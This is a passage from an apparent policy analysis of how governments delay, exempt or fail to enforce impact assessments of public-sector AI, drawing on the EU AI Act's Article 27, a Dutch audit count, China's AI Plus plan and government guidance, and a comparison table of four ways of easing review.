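The last line matters most for agencies that already use AI. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, says that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, but that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits agency that introduces its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without an Article 27 assessment. If it introduced the tool a month later, it would have to do the assessment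 first. Agencies thus have a reason to deploy before the deadline so they can postpone the review.

EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that suppliers need were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise the rules. These are good reasons to give suppliers more time, but they are less convincing for Article 27, because an agency doesn't need a finished product standard to describe whom its tool might harm or how a claimant could complain. It does need information from the supplier, however, and the supplier's duties also start later.

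The Commission proposed the delay about six weeks after it published the Apply AI strategy. The timing fits a general turn toward adoption, but work on the standards was behind schedule before either document appeared, so the strategy may not have caused the delay.

Some of the amendments should help review. Organizations that use AI may now process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers gave the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias can keep certain groups from public services. A European agency could use this power to test whether its ranking tool falsely flags people of one ethnic origin more often than others, a comparison that OMB stopped requiring in 2025. But the amendments also weakened the duty on staff training. Organizations that use AI must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, but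 they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

An American Chief AI Officer who grants a waiver must justify it for a particular system and report it to OMB. The European delay covers every public body at once, and none of them has to explain why it needs the time. But an agency cannot choose which of its tools benefit, and the delay ends on a fixed date unless lawmakers change it again, whereas a waiver can continue for years if the official renews it.

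Article 46 of the AI Act is closer to a waiver. It lets a national authority allow a specific high-risk system into use before the supplier has completed the required product checks, but only for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public security. It does not excuse a public body from assessing the system's effects on rights.

Public bodies do not have to complete an Article 27 assessment until December 2027, so compliance cannot be measured before then. They still have other duties, including an assessment under data protection law, as in Britain. That assessment would normally cover the ranking tool. The delay may also widely affect formal protections for the public. Adams and colleagues credit the AI Act with about two thirds of the enforceable protections that the 135 countries they cover have gained since the index's first edition.

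### The Dutch count of missing assessments

A Dutch audit provides a baseline from before the duty and the Apply AI strategy. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and performance, published *Focus on AI in Central Government*. It had asked 70 government organizations about their AI and counted 433 systems, many of them still experiments. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and only about 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register.

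These figures show that public bodies in a wealthy country with capable auditors often adopted AI without a risk assessment when no AI-specific law required one. They don't mean that half of the systems broke the law, since many did simple internal work and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not started. The court relied on what the organizations reported, so it could not judge the quality of each assessment. In 2022, it had audited a smaller group of nine government algorithms more closely and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

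A second count after December 2027 could show whether a legal duty increases the share of systems with an assessment. The auditors would need to separate new systems from those that don't have to comply until 2030. They would also need to check how organizations classify their systems, because the AI Act gives organizations a reason to place doubtful ones in a lower risk category. Reclassifying unassessed systems could raise the share with an assessment even if organizations carried out no more assessments.

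### China's targets and its guidance for government offices

China has set the most ambitious targets. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for uptake of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets cover the economy and society as a whole. Public administration is one of the plan's six areas, but the plan sets no separate percentage for government offices. Local officials may still treat the national figures as a measure of their performance, since a visible AI project is an easy way to show support for a central policy.

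Some local governments had already begun adopting AI. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees", based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for tasks such as drafting and checking documents. The announcement suggests enthusiasm, but it doesn't show what testing the district did beforehand.

In October 2025, China's internet regulator and main economic planning agency issued national guidance on government use of large models. It recommends using the models in public services, office work and decision support, but only in a supporting role. It warns about false answers and tells offices to keep state secrets out of the models. It also tells officials to avoid building duplicate systems or creating projects just for show. That last warning suggests that the central government saw a risk that local offices would adopt AI to look modern. Such guidance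 can strongly influence officials in China because their superiors can discipline them, but it gives the public no right to see an assessment.

In April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments also issued trial measures on ethics review, which the blog b2fxxx (2026) reproduces in machine translation. Their stated aim is to regulate the ethics of AI technology activities and promote fair, safe and responsible innovation. The measures cover AI activities in general, so they are not a direct counterpart to the impact assessments that American or Korean agencies make of their own tools.

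No public data exist for calculating how well Chinese offices follow these rules. Das and Guha found an official website where people can look up individual filings, but no release of the underlying data, and they left it out of their comparison. Chinese authorities may hold good internal records, but outsiders can't tell whether a local office tested its chatbot, or whether anyone corrected an office that didn't.

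### Four ways of easing review

Governments can ease a duty to review without repealing it. They can exempt some uses, delay the duty, let the agency decide whether to review, or keep the duty without enforcing it.

| | Example | Who decides | What outsiders can check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A Korean agency head calls the ranking tool simple and repetitive | The agency head, after consulting the interior minister | The reasons, if the agency publishes them | No date in the reported exemptions |
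| Delay | A European agency introduces the tool in November 2027 | EU lawmakers, for all agencies | The dates in the law | August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Discretion | A Japanese ministry hears the board's concerns about a chatbot and goes ahead | The ministry | The advice, if the board or ministry publishes it | No fixed date |
| Non-enforcement | An agency skips a required assessment and no authority reacts | Nobody, formally | What auditors and journalists find | When an authority starts to act |

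An exemption can sensibly spare staff from assessing a spelling checker, but its weakness is that the person who decides often wants the tool. South Korea's requirement to consult the minister adds an outside opinion, and the minister could publish how often agencies disregard it. In the United States, a finding that a tool is not high-impact works similarly, and a waiver is a more demanding form of exemption.

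Delay covers the most systems at once, including some of the riskiest, and applies equally to careful and careless agencies. But it is public, and agencies can use the time to train staff and practice on tools they already have. Whether European agencies do so will depend partly on what their governments ask of them before 2027.

Discretion works well where officials have the time and incentive to be careful. A Japanese ministry might follow all the advice it receives, and a skilled team could design better checks than any form requires. But adoption pressure is most likely to matter where review is discretionary, because officials can do less of it without breaking a rule or asking permission.

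Non-enforcement is the hardest to detect, because the written duty reads the same whether or not anyone follows it. Korea's grace period on fines is an unusually open case, since the ministry announced it in advance and companies still have to comply. More often, outsiders have to look for signs that a policy is in use. Using data up to September 2025, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a government had an active AI policy. Some of the other policies may have been implemented without leaving public evidence, but only 28 of the 135 countries had set up an independent oversight body that could check.

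Public registers are a weak substitute for such a body. Das and Guha cite a survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government but only three required agencies to list their uses. The registers they compared rarely included questions about risks, appeals or outside evaluation, so an agency could complete its entry without mentioning that it had not done an assessment.

EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI partly because national supervisory bodies were not ready. If those bodies are still short of staff when the rules take effect in December 2027, few officials will be available to check whether public agencies meet their legal duty to assess their AI.
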